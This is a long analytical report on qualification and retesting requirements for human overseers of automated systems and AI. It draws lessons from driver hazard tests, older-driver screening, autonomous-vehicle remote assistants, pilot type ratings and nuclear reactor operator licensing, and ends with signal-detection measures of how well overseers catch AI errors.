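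Even a stronger predictor would mostly flag people who do not go on to crash. If 8 of every 100 drivers crash in a year, the relative risk of 1.83 from New South Wales would raise that to about 15 among people who had failed repeatedly, leaving about 85 of every 100 without a crash.

Whether such a test is worth using depends on what happens to the people who fail. An extra lesson is a small burden, so requiring all 200 to take one could be reasonable even though most do not need it. A permanent ban would need much better evidence about each person. Raftery and Wundersitz similarly think repeated failure may be a suitable reason to refer someone for training, but advise against labelling a driver unsafe on the test result alone.

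### What happened when Britain made the test compulsory

Britain introduced its hazard perception test in November 2002, partway through a survey by Wells and colleagues, so they could compare drivers who had taken the test with those who had qualified without it. After adjusting for age, sex, experience and amount of driving, they found that the tested group reported 3% fewer crashes in their first year. This figure excludes crashes during low-speed manoeuvres and those for which the driver accepted no blame.

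If 8 in 100 new drivers would otherwise have had such a crash, a 3% reduction means one fewer crash for roughly every 400 drivers. That might still justify a short computer test. However, the evidence is uncertain because only about half the people who received the first questionnaire replied, and they reported their own crashes. The Department for Transport also cautions that the study's associations may not be causal.

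Even if the test did prevent crashes, it may have done so by delaying when people drive alone rather than by identifying dangerous drivers. Raftery and Wundersitz found no study of how hazard tests affect safety, but think delay is probably the main mechanism. People who fail spend longer driving under supervision, and the early months of driving alone are the most dangerous. TRL describes a survey in which 911 American high-school students reported 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles during their first 250 miles after getting a licence. The rate was around 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. If delay explains the benefit, a compulsory period of supervised practice might achieve as much as the test.

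A compulsory test also changes how people prepare. By the time of the British study, 96% of candidates were using practice materials for the hazard test. If these materials help people notice danger, even candidates who would have passed anyway become safer, and comparing those who pass with those who fail won't show this benefit. If people mostly learn how to pass the test, scores will rise without a reduction in crashes.

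Randomised trials of training give some reason to worry that higher test scores may not lead to fewer crashes. In the Californian trial, a 40-minute session clearly raised scores on the hazard test, but trained drivers as a whole did not crash less. Trained men crashed less often than untrained men, while trained women crashed slightly more often than untrained women, though the difference among women could easily have been due to chance.

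In *Driver2020*, Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) randomly offered online hazard training to learner drivers in Britain. They found almost no difference in collisions between the 769 people offered training who supplied data and 925 who received no offer. Many people who received the offer never did the training, and the pandemic disrupted both lessons and driving, so the trial shows that a voluntary offer achieved little, but not that the training is useless. Learners who completed at least one module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, compared with 1.37 in the control group, but they had chosen to do the training and may have been keener to begin with.

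A more intensive course did change behaviour. Horswill and colleagues ran a trial in 2022 with six weekly half-hour sessions built around videos of real crashes, and recorded participants' driving with dashcams. An average of eight weeks after the course, trained drivers braked heavily less often and sped less than the control group. These results are better evidence than a higher test score, but they don't show whether crashes fell. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that sending failed candidates for training could be counterproductive if it helps them pass without making them safer.

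### Screening older drivers

Medical screening can end a person's driving rather than just delay it, as learner tests do. The people who have to stop have often organised their lives around a car, so what they do afterwards matters a great deal.

Denmark introduced a cognitive test for older drivers renewing their licences. In 2012 the gerontologist Anu Siren reported that the number of older drivers involved in fatal crashes did not fall by a statistically significant amount after the change, while significantly more older people died as pedestrians, cyclists or other unprotected road users. Younger people showed no such increase, which makes it less likely that Danish roads had become more dangerous for everyone outside a car. More likely, some older people stopped driving and switched to riskier ways of travelling. However, fatal crashes are rare in a small country, so a moderate benefit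 for drivers could have gone undetected.

Since 2009, Japan has required drivers aged 75 or over to take cognitive screening tests when they renew their licences, according to *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*. Since March 2017, anyone whose result suggests dementia has also had to see a doctor, and they can lose their licence if the doctor diagnoses it. Haruhiko Inada and colleagues studied the effect of the 2017 reform using data on nearly 603,000 collisions and 197,000 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, all involving people aged 70 or over.

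By the end of 2019, the reform had led to an estimated 3,670 fewer collisions among drivers aged 75 or over than existing trends implied (interval 2,104 to 5,125). Over the same period, there were about 959 additional injuries to older pedestrians and cyclists. The Hospitalist gives an interval of 24 to 1,834 for that increase, so its size is very uncertain.

The central estimates amount to about one extra injury for every four collisions avoided. Subtracting the injuries from the collisions would not give the net benefit, because a broken hip may matter more than several dented cars. Collisions fell only among men, who are more likely than women to hold a licence at that age, while injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rose in some age groups of both sexes. Some women may have lost lifts from husbands who had stopped driving, though Inada's figures cannot establish that.

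Comparisons across Europe offer little support for strict licence renewal rules. *The licensing of older drivers in Europe* (2008) covers seven countries and reports no evidence that any renewal procedure or medical examination affected the overall safety of drivers aged 65 or over. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom had some of the most relaxed rules and the lowest death rates among older car drivers. But both countries may have safer roads for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that relaxed rules do no harm. The comparison is more useful as evidence on mobility, because fewer older people held licences where rules were strict. In about half the European countries with suitable data, people over 65 were more likely to die as pedestrians than as car drivers.

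### American renewal rules

American states have changed their license renewal rules at different times, so researchers can compare each state before and after a change. In *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers*, Tefft (2014) did this for 46 states between 1986 and 2011. He used drivers aged 40 to 54 as a reference group to account for other influences on road deaths.

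The fatal crash rate among drivers aged 85 or over fell by 31% (interval 3% to 52%) where states required in-person renewal, and by 36% where drivers could renew by post or online but had to pass a vision test. Adding a vision test to in-person renewal produced no further reduction. Tefft found no significant effect of any renewal rule on drivers younger than 85.

The visit to the office may therefore have mattered more than the eye test. Tefft suggests that staff may notice signs of frailty or confusion and refer those people for closer assessment. In one Missouri study, licensing staff made 27% of the referrals, most often because a person had difficulty walking, seemed confused or looked frail. Having to visit an office may also discourage people from renewing, including some who drive well.

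Tefft also found no benefit from knowledge tests, road tests or laws that require doctors to report patients, but had little data on them. Only four states had required any drivers to take a knowledge test at renewal, and three had required a road test. No state adopted or repealed a reporting law during the period, so Tefft could only compare different states. Tefft warned against treating the results as strong evidence that such rules do not work.

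In *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement*, Hamann, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied 13 states from 2000 to 2019. Seven of these states relaxed their rules on renewal periods or in-person renewal, and none tightened them. Among drivers aged 65 to 74, crash rates were 8% higher in places that required in-person renewal less often than every other time than in places that required it every time. Among drivers aged 75 or over, looser rules were associated with an 18% higher injury rate five years later.

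There are reasons to doubt these results. The same analysis also produced crash rates 15% to 16% higher among drivers aged 40 to 64. Those estimates were not statistically significant, but they suggest that something else about the states with loose rules may have contributed, since frailty is unlikely to explain crashes at 45. When Hamann and colleagues looked only at states that had changed their rules, the increase for drivers aged 65 to 74 shrank to 2% and was no longer significant. The interval for the 18% injury figure starts at zero.

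A Utah study found no reduction in injuries or deaths after the state required a vision test at every renewal from age 65. Research on compulsory road tests for older drivers is mixed, and one Australian study found higher rates of fatal and serious crashes. There is reasonable support for requiring the very oldest drivers to appear in person, but the case for additional routine tests is much weaker.

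### Warnings from doctors

Ontario's mandatory reporting by doctors is more selective than screening drivers by age. Doctors must warn the patients they report, and they receive a small fee for doing so. The authorities may then suspend the patient's licence, though not always at once. Fewer than 0.5% of drivers get a warning, according to CityNews 1130 (2012).

In 2012 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues published a study of about 100,000 patients who had received these warnings. In the three years before the warning, the patients had 4.76 crashes a year per 1,000 people, counting only crashes in which they were driving and that led to an emergency-department visit, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported. In the year after, the rate was 2.73, or about two fewer crashes per 1,000 people. The researchers put the reduction at 45%, though these rates give about 43%.

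The patients had started with about twice the general population's crash rate, according to Reuters. That helps explain why the warnings might work better than mass screening, since doctors had already used what they knew of each patient to pick out a higher-risk group. But after the warnings, some patients' depression worsened and patients visited their doctors less often, as ECRI reported in *Physician Warnings for Unfit Drivers Reduce Risk of Road Crashes, Study Shows* (2012). People who avoid their doctor may miss treatment for the condition that prompted the warning.

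The doctors did not issue warnings at random, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the warnings from other changes. For example, a recent crash might prompt a warning. The period before the warning would then contain unusually many crashes, and crashes would fall somewhat afterward whatever the doctor did. Measuring that period over three years reduces this problem but does not remove it. However, emergency visits for crashes in which the patients were not driving did not fall significantly, so a general drop in travel or hospital visits is unlikely to explain the result.

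The finding also does not justify testing everyone. In a later review, Redelmeier (2014) concluded that medical warnings help prevent serious collisions, but that the value of screening patients whose fitness is unclear is uncertain.

### Why the results differ

Tefft and Siren counted fatal crashes, while Inada counted police-reported collisions and Redelmeier counted emergency visits. A rule could prevent hundreds of minor collisions without visibly changing the number of deaths. The number of fatal crashes also depends on people's fragility, not just their driving, since an 85-year-old may die in an impact that a 45-year-old would survive.

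The measured effect of screening also depends on whether crashes are counted per resident or per driver. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 older residents, 800 drive and 40 crash each year. A new screening rule leads 160 of the drivers, who are as safe as the rest, to stop driving. Crashes fall to 32 a year, a reduction of one fifth per resident. But 5% of drivers still crash each year, as before, so the rule has not made the average driver safer.

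Siren objected that the Japanese study measured collisions per head of population instead of per driver or per kilometre. This is a good objection to the claim that screening removed unfit drivers, but population is the right denominator for judging total harm, provided that researchers also count people hurt outside cars. In the American studies, Tefft counted only drivers in fatal crashes, and Hamann and colleagues excluded passengers and people outside vehicles, so neither study could have detected the shift in injuries that appeared in Denmark and Japan.

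Many more drivers can drop out before a screening test than fail it. After Florida began to require a vision test of drivers aged 80 or over who renewed by post or online, 20% of eligible drivers did not try to renew. Of those who tried, 93% succeeded, so only about 6 in every 100 eligible drivers tried and failed. Some of those who did not try may have known that their sight was poor, and others may have already stopped driving. Anyone who credits the vision test with the later 17% fall in fatal crashes has to consider the drivers who did not try as well as those who failed.

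The harms of giving up driving also go beyond road injuries. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* cites a systematic review that linked giving up driving to depressive symptoms and declining general health, though poor health can also be the reason people stop. Screening everyone above a certain age imposes these harms on a group that is not the most dangerous on the road. *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan* (Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara, 2024) found that older licence holders caused more collisions per driver than middle-aged ones but fewer than young ones.

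### What carries over to other licences

A licensing body should check its test against the outcome it cares about, and check again when the content changes. In Britain, the authorities began replacing the filmed clips in the hazard perception test with computer-generated versions in 2015, but nobody validated the new clips until Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) did so in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*. Experienced drivers scored 55.6 out of 100 on average and learners 48.3, which is reassuring, although two clips did not show the expected pattern. This is indirect evidence, because the study compared scores with driving experience, not with crashes. Helman and colleagues recommend tracking candidates' collisions after the test and relating them to their scores, and an exam for AI overseers would need the same kind of follow-up.

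Licensing bodies should also count the harm that a qualification requirement shifts elsewhere. If a benefits agency stops officials who fail an assessment from reviewing fraud flags, colleagues may take on their files and have less time for each one, or the agency may let more flags stand without a proper review. More claimants could then wrongly lose their payments even as error rates improve among the officials who passed. To detect this, the agency would have to measure wrong decisions across all its claims, including those that no qualified official had time to read.

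The evidence from Ontario favours closer assessment of people who give specific cause for concern. The agency might therefore look into an official who has missed several obvious errors before imposing a demanding test on all staff. The consequence should also match the strength of the evidence, since a weak predictor may justify extra supervision but not dismissal.

A 3% fall in crashes after a hazard test can't be used to estimate what an overseer exam would achieve, because the tasks and the causes of error are too different. But agencies have some advantages over road authorities in testing whether an exam works. Helman and colleagues note that linking a hazard test to crashes typically takes thousands of drivers and at least 6 to 12 months, because crashes are rare even among new drivers. Where office mistakes are more frequent and the agency can establish the right answers, it could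 get a result from fewer people. It could also introduce the exam in randomly chosen offices first and compare the wrong decisions there with those in offices still waiting. None of the countries with screening rules for older drivers appears to have run such an experiment.

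## What must supervisors of automated cars, aircraft and reactors prove?

Drivers in the crash studies controlled their own cars. People who supervise largely automated machines have jobs closer to AI oversight, and regulators set entry requirements for them too. A test driver in a self-driving car, an airline pilot on autopilot and a reactor operator all do a lot of monitoring and must act well on the rare occasions when the automation fails.

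### Test drivers in California

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads begin with a person in the driver's seat. This test driver watches the road and the car's behaviour and must be able to take over immediately. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, a test driver must meet these conditions:

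- They have held a valid driving licence for the past three years.
- They have no more than one violation point, which California gives for offences such as speeding.
- They have not been the driver at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone.
- In the past ten years they have had no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs.
- They have completed the company's training programme.

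The training must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver, who teaches the trainee what the automated system can and cannot do. It must also include practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The company must match the instruction to the trainee's experience and the maturity of the technology.

The DMV issues each test driver a permit, but the company certifies that they are competent. The regulation doesn't provide for a state examiner to watch them supervise a car. The company sends the DMV an outline of its course and reports any material change within ten business days. It must also enrol its drivers in a state scheme that alerts it to new entries on their driving records, and immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies.

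These conditions mostly concern past conduct. Requiring a clean record can reasonably screen out reckless people, but a record reflects how someone behaves while driving. A test driver's hardest task may be staying attentive for hours while the car drives itself well. Inattention was the central issue in the 2018 crash for which Arizona prosecuted an Uber test driver. Yet the regulation limits working hours only for test drivers of heavy commercial vehicles.

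### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Even after a company removes the test driver, people still help the car remotely. California adopted new rules for these people on 28 April 2026, as part of regulations that the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive in the country. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. A remote assistant does not drive the car but gives it a new goal, or gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle.

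| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, and suitable for the vehicle | Valid |
| Driving record | Same limits as for a test driver | No check required |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Training and assessment | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific requirement |
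| Power to stop the car | Required | Required |

These are the conditions for testing, and a separate article of the regulations governs commercial services.

The training rules are much more specific than Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act. The company must assess what each assistant knows about the automated system, the tools and the procedure for escalating a problem. It may assign a request only to someone it has certified for that type, and it must keep an up-to-date list of who can handle which requests. An agency could easily copy this, for example by certifying the benefits official to review flags about undeclared income but not flags about false identities.

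However, the company still writes the assessment, sets the pass mark and grades its own staff, and the regulation does not specify how often it must reassess them. The DMV also told a legislative committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid under the licence requirement, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). An assistant may therefore never have passed a test on American traffic rules.

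### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* is based on their answers.

Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and the company told a Senate hearing that some are in the Philippines. It requires its overseas staff to hold a local driving licence but not a US one. No other company has a similar policy, although Motional employs a few assistants who could not get a licence because of a physical disability. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, which in California would make them remote drivers. No federal standard governs any of these operations, so, except in states with their own rules, each company decides what its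 assistants must know.

Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because traffic rules differ between countries. This is a fair concern, and Waymo could address it fairly cheaply by giving overseas staff a theory test on the rules where its cars operate. An American road test would add less, since assistants do not steer or brake.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the assistants make mistakes, even when individual errors are known.

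The figure would also help show what kind of fitness the job demands. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If every car were on the road and asked for help once an hour, each agent would receive a request about every 84 seconds, and the main danger would be overload. If each car asked only once every ten hours, requests would arrive about 14 minutes apart, and the main danger would be boredom.

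### Waymo's checks and its defence

The staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which also lists the checks on its agents. All agents must hold a driving licence. Waymo reviews their driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs when they start and periodically afterwards, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. A separately certified team, based entirely in the United States, handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision.

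Waymo's requirements are in some respects stricter than California's testing rules, which do not require a check of an assistant's driving record. But most of them concern character and fitness, and Waymo's account gives no pass mark for the task itself, answering a car's queries correctly from video and other data.

Waymo's defence is that its agents advise but do not drive. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. The automated system sends them a specific question and can use or reject the answer.

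In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. Waymo has called such advice "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just an input, since a computer in a modern car decides how to respond to it.

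California's definitions give some support to each side. The DMV defines the driving task to include recognising and classifying objects around the vehicle, which an assistant seems to do when identifying a school bus for the car. But the definition of a remote assistant expressly covers giving information to a car that cannot manage a situation, and distinguishes this from remote driving. If regulators adopted Koopman's view, many assistants would need a state permit and a clean driving record.

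The label would matter less if the rules focused on the consequences of a wrong answer. An assistant who wrongly says that a parked van is empty can delay a journey, while one who misreads a traffic light can cause a crash. California's certification by type of request allows a company to demand more of assistants who answer the riskier questions, but does not require it to.

### The school bus in Austin

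An incident in Texas suggests that a driving licence may be weak evidence of an assistant's competence. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

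Markey's office questioned whether the assistant held a US licence. The assistant almost certainly did, because the NTSB placed the assistant in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. Five other vehicles, presumably with licensed drivers, also passed the bus illegally.

To answer correctly, the assistant had to recognise the school bus and its signals on a screen, and know what to do if the picture was unclear. A theory test checks whether applicants know that they must stop for a school bus, but the assistant did not need that knowledge because the car had already stopped and had only sent a question about what was in front of it. Waymo's licence requirement and background checks do not measure the skills the assistant needed. Its colour-vision test is more relevant, but someone who passes it may still answer too quickly.

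A better test would use recordings of buses with their lights on, off or partly hidden, and count how often each assistant wrongly answered "No". The company could also teach assistants to answer "Yes" when in doubt, since a mistaken "No" can endanger a child, while the opposite mistake causes only a short delay. School buses were an obvious subject for training by then, because Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

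Even so, training may not have been the problem. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and a poor image or confusing screen could mislead even a well-trained assistant. Connection delay is a less likely explanation, since Waymo's median one-way delay for its American centres is about 150 milliseconds and the bus's signals were on for much longer.

In this incident the car acted on a person's mistake, whereas the usual worry about oversight is that a person will accept a machine's mistake. Waymo told Markey the following month, though, that the system can reject an assistant's suggestions. Giving overseers more power to override a system helps only if they are right often enough when they disagree with it. An assessment of the benefits official should therefore include correct flags as well as wrong ones, and count how many of each the official clears.

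### Germany's technical supervisor

German law requires every driverless vehicle in regular service to have a technical supervisor who can deactivate the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The required qualifications appear in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a transport ministry ordinance that legislators last amended in May 2026.

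The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the matching class. They must prove their reliability with a criminal-record certificate and extracts from the driving registers, and anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible.

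The authority approves the operating area only if the supervisor meets these conditions, so the vehicle's operator must satisfy it about staff before the service starts, unlike an EU deployer under the AI Act. The operator must report staff changes without delay, and the authority must revoke its approval if the conditions are no longer met.

The engineering requirement caused an early dispute. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2021) argued in its comments on the draft that operators of large fleets needed to divide the work and that supervisors should be able to call on people trained for particular tasks. The final ordinance does allow helpers. They need three years' work experience with transport or motor vehicles instead of a degree, and a matching driving licence if they will drive the vehicle manually or approve manoeuvres. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest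 gestalten* (February 2026), Bitkom was still calling for more practical rules on technical supervision.

The rules for helpers are in one way better designed than those for the supervisor. Helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year, including on significant changes to the vehicle or its software, and each course ends with a practical test on simulated faults. The ordinance sets no such interval for the supervisor, who could qualify with a degree earned 20 years ago and one completed course. An engineering degree probably helps the supervisor carry out the duty to find out why a vehicle has stopped itself before letting it continue. It is much weaker evidence that the supervisor will notice a bad manoeuvre in time, which the annual test could measure directly.

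### Pilots and aircraft types

Aviation regulators have long required pilots to qualify separately on each type of complex aircraft. A pilot needs a type rating as well as a general licence to command a large aircraft or a jet. An Airbus A320 captain who wants to command a Boeing 737 must first take a course on that aircraft and pass a practical test, usually in a simulator.

In the European Union, pilots must also renew an airliner type rating every year by passing a proficiency check with an examiner. Airlines must run their own checks too, normally every six months. Pilots are therefore retested far more often than drivers renew a car licence, and on skill as well as health.

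Simulators let examiners stage rare dangers that a road test has to leave to chance. A flight examiner, for example, can make an engine fail during take-off, give every pilot the same emergency, and see exactly what each one does. But pilots know they are being tested, so the check is a better measure of how they respond to an emergency than of how alert they are on a quiet night flight.

The pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, held the right qualification, but the people who set the training had left out a change to the automation. The MAX shared a type rating with earlier 737s, so their pilots could switch to it after a short computer-based course. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Before the MAX returned to service, the US Federal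 Aviation Administration required its pilots to train in a simulator.

Whenever a provider retrains its model, the people who oversee it may lack the training they need for the new version. If the provider alone decides whether an update is big enough to require new training for overseers, it has the same commercial reason as an aircraft manufacturer to decide that it isn't.

### Reactor operators

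The strictest of these regimes covers the people at the controls of American nuclear reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires each of them to hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence covers only the plant named on it and expires after six years or when the operator leaves the job.

An applicant must pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. The written examination samples 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and usually a session in a simulator that reproduces its control room. Before applying, the trainee must have carried out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or the rate of its nuclear reaction, either at the plant or in the simulator. A simulator used for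 this must model the plant's most recent load of fuel.

People who fail must wait two months before applying again. The wait is six months after a second refusal and two years after each later one. Each time, the employer must describe the applicant's extra training.

Licensed operators then have to keep proving themselves:

- Every quarter they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a licensed role. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming.
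- Every year they take an operating test.
- They follow a continuous retraining programme in cycles of up to two years, with a comprehensive written examination.
- Every two years they have a medical examination, and the NRC can attach conditions to a licence to accommodate a health problem.

The standard retraining programme lists 27 situations, and operators must practise 12 of them every year. Many are failures that an operator may never meet in a career, such as a large loss of coolant. One of the 27 is a malfunction in an automatic control system, so operators regularly practise responding to faults in the automation itself.

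A power company may draw on its knowledge of the plant to write and grade the written examination and prepare the operating test. It must follow the NRC's criteria and get the NRC's approval before using either test, so it cannot lower the standard on its own. The NRC can also take over the work. During retraining, the company usually runs the tests under a programme that the NRC has approved.

A 1982 law required the NRC to set simulator training requirements, and the NRC did so in a 1987 rule, according to the Federal Register (1994). Part 55 may change soon, since the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a proposed rule that affects it.

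### What strict licensing depends on

The regimes differ most in who judges the supervisor and how often.

| Supervisor | What the qualification covers | Who judges competence | Required retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California test driver | The company's automated system | The company | No set interval |
| California remote assistant | Each type of request | The company | No set interval |
| German technical supervisor | A particular vehicle | The manufacturer trains, and an authority checks the evidence | None for the supervisor, yearly for helpers |
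| EU airline pilot | An aircraft type | Examiners under rules set by a regulator | Yearly, plus airline checks every six months |
| US reactor operator | One plant | The NRC, or the employer under NRC approval | Operating test every year |

The good safety records of aviation and nuclear power are only weak evidence that their licensing rules work, because both industries also have backup systems and investigate accidents thoroughly, and there are no airlines or power plants with unlicensed staff to compare them with. The case for these licences rests mainly on how closely the tests resemble the job. Four conditions make such tests possible, and AI oversight meets some of them more fully than others.

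A type rating is worth the cost because thousands of aircraft share a cockpit design. Reactors are less uniform, so the NRC licenses operators for a single plant. Overseers of AI systems can likewise be tested even though the systems vary, but at a higher cost per overseer. Frequent updates to AI systems are harder to handle because they have no real parallel at a power plant, where the physics stays the same even if the design changes.

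A simulator would be easier to build for the benefits agency than for a reactor. A reactor simulator needs a replica control room and a model of the plant, but the benefits official already works at a screen, so a copy of the usual software loaded with old claims would look exactly like the job. The main expense would be establishing the right answer for each claim. Right answers are easier to establish in some fields than others. A hospital can often learn from later tests whether a scan showed cancer, but an employer may never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

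Engineers can list the ways a pump or an engine fails, and the equipment often sets off an alarm. A wrong fraud score usually comes with no alarm and looks just like a correct one. In this respect the official's work is closer to that of airport X-ray screeners, who must find rare threats among ordinary bags. A provider can still list the errors it has found, such as a tendency to flag people with irregular wages, and the agency can base its test on them. The test will miss undiscovered errors, as the 737 MAX training did.

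The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, so the NRC can approve examinations plant by plant. No authority could examine every recruiter, loan officer and caseworker who works with AI. But a regulator could borrow the NRC's division of labour by publishing criteria, having deployers write their own tests, and inspecting a sample of the tests and results. Without this check, a deployer under pressure to clear a backlog could lower the pass mark.

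Reactor operators lose their active status if they spend too little time at the controls. An agency could set a similar minimum for people who oversee its AI systems without waiting for a regulator. Many AI overseers review the system's output as a small part of another job, and an official who sees fraud flags one afternoon a month may forget what the scores mean.

The NRC's new Part 53 creates a lighter category, the "generally licensed reactor operator", for plants that do not rely on human action to control the accidents they must withstand. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that these operators replace individually licensed ones at such plants. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) also links the change to designs that need no human help with core safety functions.

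Waymo's argument that its assistants only advise follows a similar logic, since a person on whom safety does not depend should need to prove less. But a reactor's designer must demonstrate to the NRC that safety does not depend on the operators before the lighter rules apply. An AI provider could seek the same relief by showing that its system is safe when nobody corrects it. It would also have to show what happens when a person corrects the system wrongly, because the car in Austin had already stopped for the bus when an assistant gave it wrong advice.

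## Who is good at catching AI errors, and does training help?

A qualification rule for AI overseers assumes that some people catch AI errors better than others and that training can improve this skill. Researchers have tested the first assumption fairly often, mostly on doctors, but have rarely tested the second.

### What the task demands

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer can do this only if four conditions hold.

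| Condition | What the benefits official needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to clear a flag that really stops the harm | Mostly the system and the employer |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the claim, the score and the options to recognise a wrong flag | The official's expertise, but also the screen and the time allowed |
| Self-control | The alertness and freedom to decide and then act | The official's state, but also the hours and the dullness of the work |
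| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent wrongful decisions | The official's motives, but also the employer's targets |

Causal power is close to authority, and self-control overlaps with fitness, but fitting intentions have no counterpart in competence, fitness or authority. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour. This person could be knowledgeable, alert and fully authorised. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because they treat it as something that makes the conditions more likely to hold.

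Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and classify only six as individual: training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias. An employer can look for expertise and conscientiousness when hiring, but exhaustion and motivation depend heavily on the job. Automation bias tends to grow when a system is reliable, because checking it so rarely reveals an error. Training is the only factor they link to all four conditions. That claim is conceptual, and they acknowledge that parts of the scheme still need empirical research.

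The conditions can also affect one another. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash. The experiment recorded how knowledgeable participants felt rather than what they knew, but the results suggest that an employer who takes away an overseer's power may also weaken the overseer's grasp of the situation.

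### Domain experts and oversight specialists

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. Domain experts can judge an output because they know the work, while oversight experts have trained to detect AI failures. The benefits official is a domain expert. An oversight expert might know little about benefits law but notice that flags on self-employed claimants have doubled since the last update.

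Hospitals may need two kinds of overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the system works. If the tool's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, it would make one more error in every hundred scans, and even an excellent radiologist reading scans one at a time would be very unlikely to notice. The safety officer could see the change in the totals but could not tell whether a particular patient was bleeding.

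A single qualification would therefore suit neither job well. A course in statistics and monitoring would waste much of the radiologist's time, and a medical degree would be an odd requirement for someone who mainly reads error logs.

### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to object

An overseer who objects to every output will catch every error but also reject every correct output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend measuring oversight with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It separately measures how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they object when they have some evidence of an error.

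*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. They use the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs the person objects to, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of right outputs they object to:

**d′ = z(H) − z(FA)**

**c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]**

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A higher threshold c means they want more evidence before they object.

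Suppose the benefits official reviews 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. The figures below are invented to show how two kinds of training could work.

| | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared by mistake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After a lecture on the dangers of trusting the score | 80 of 100 | 220 of 900 | 1.53 | −0.07 |
| After practice on old claims with known errors | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

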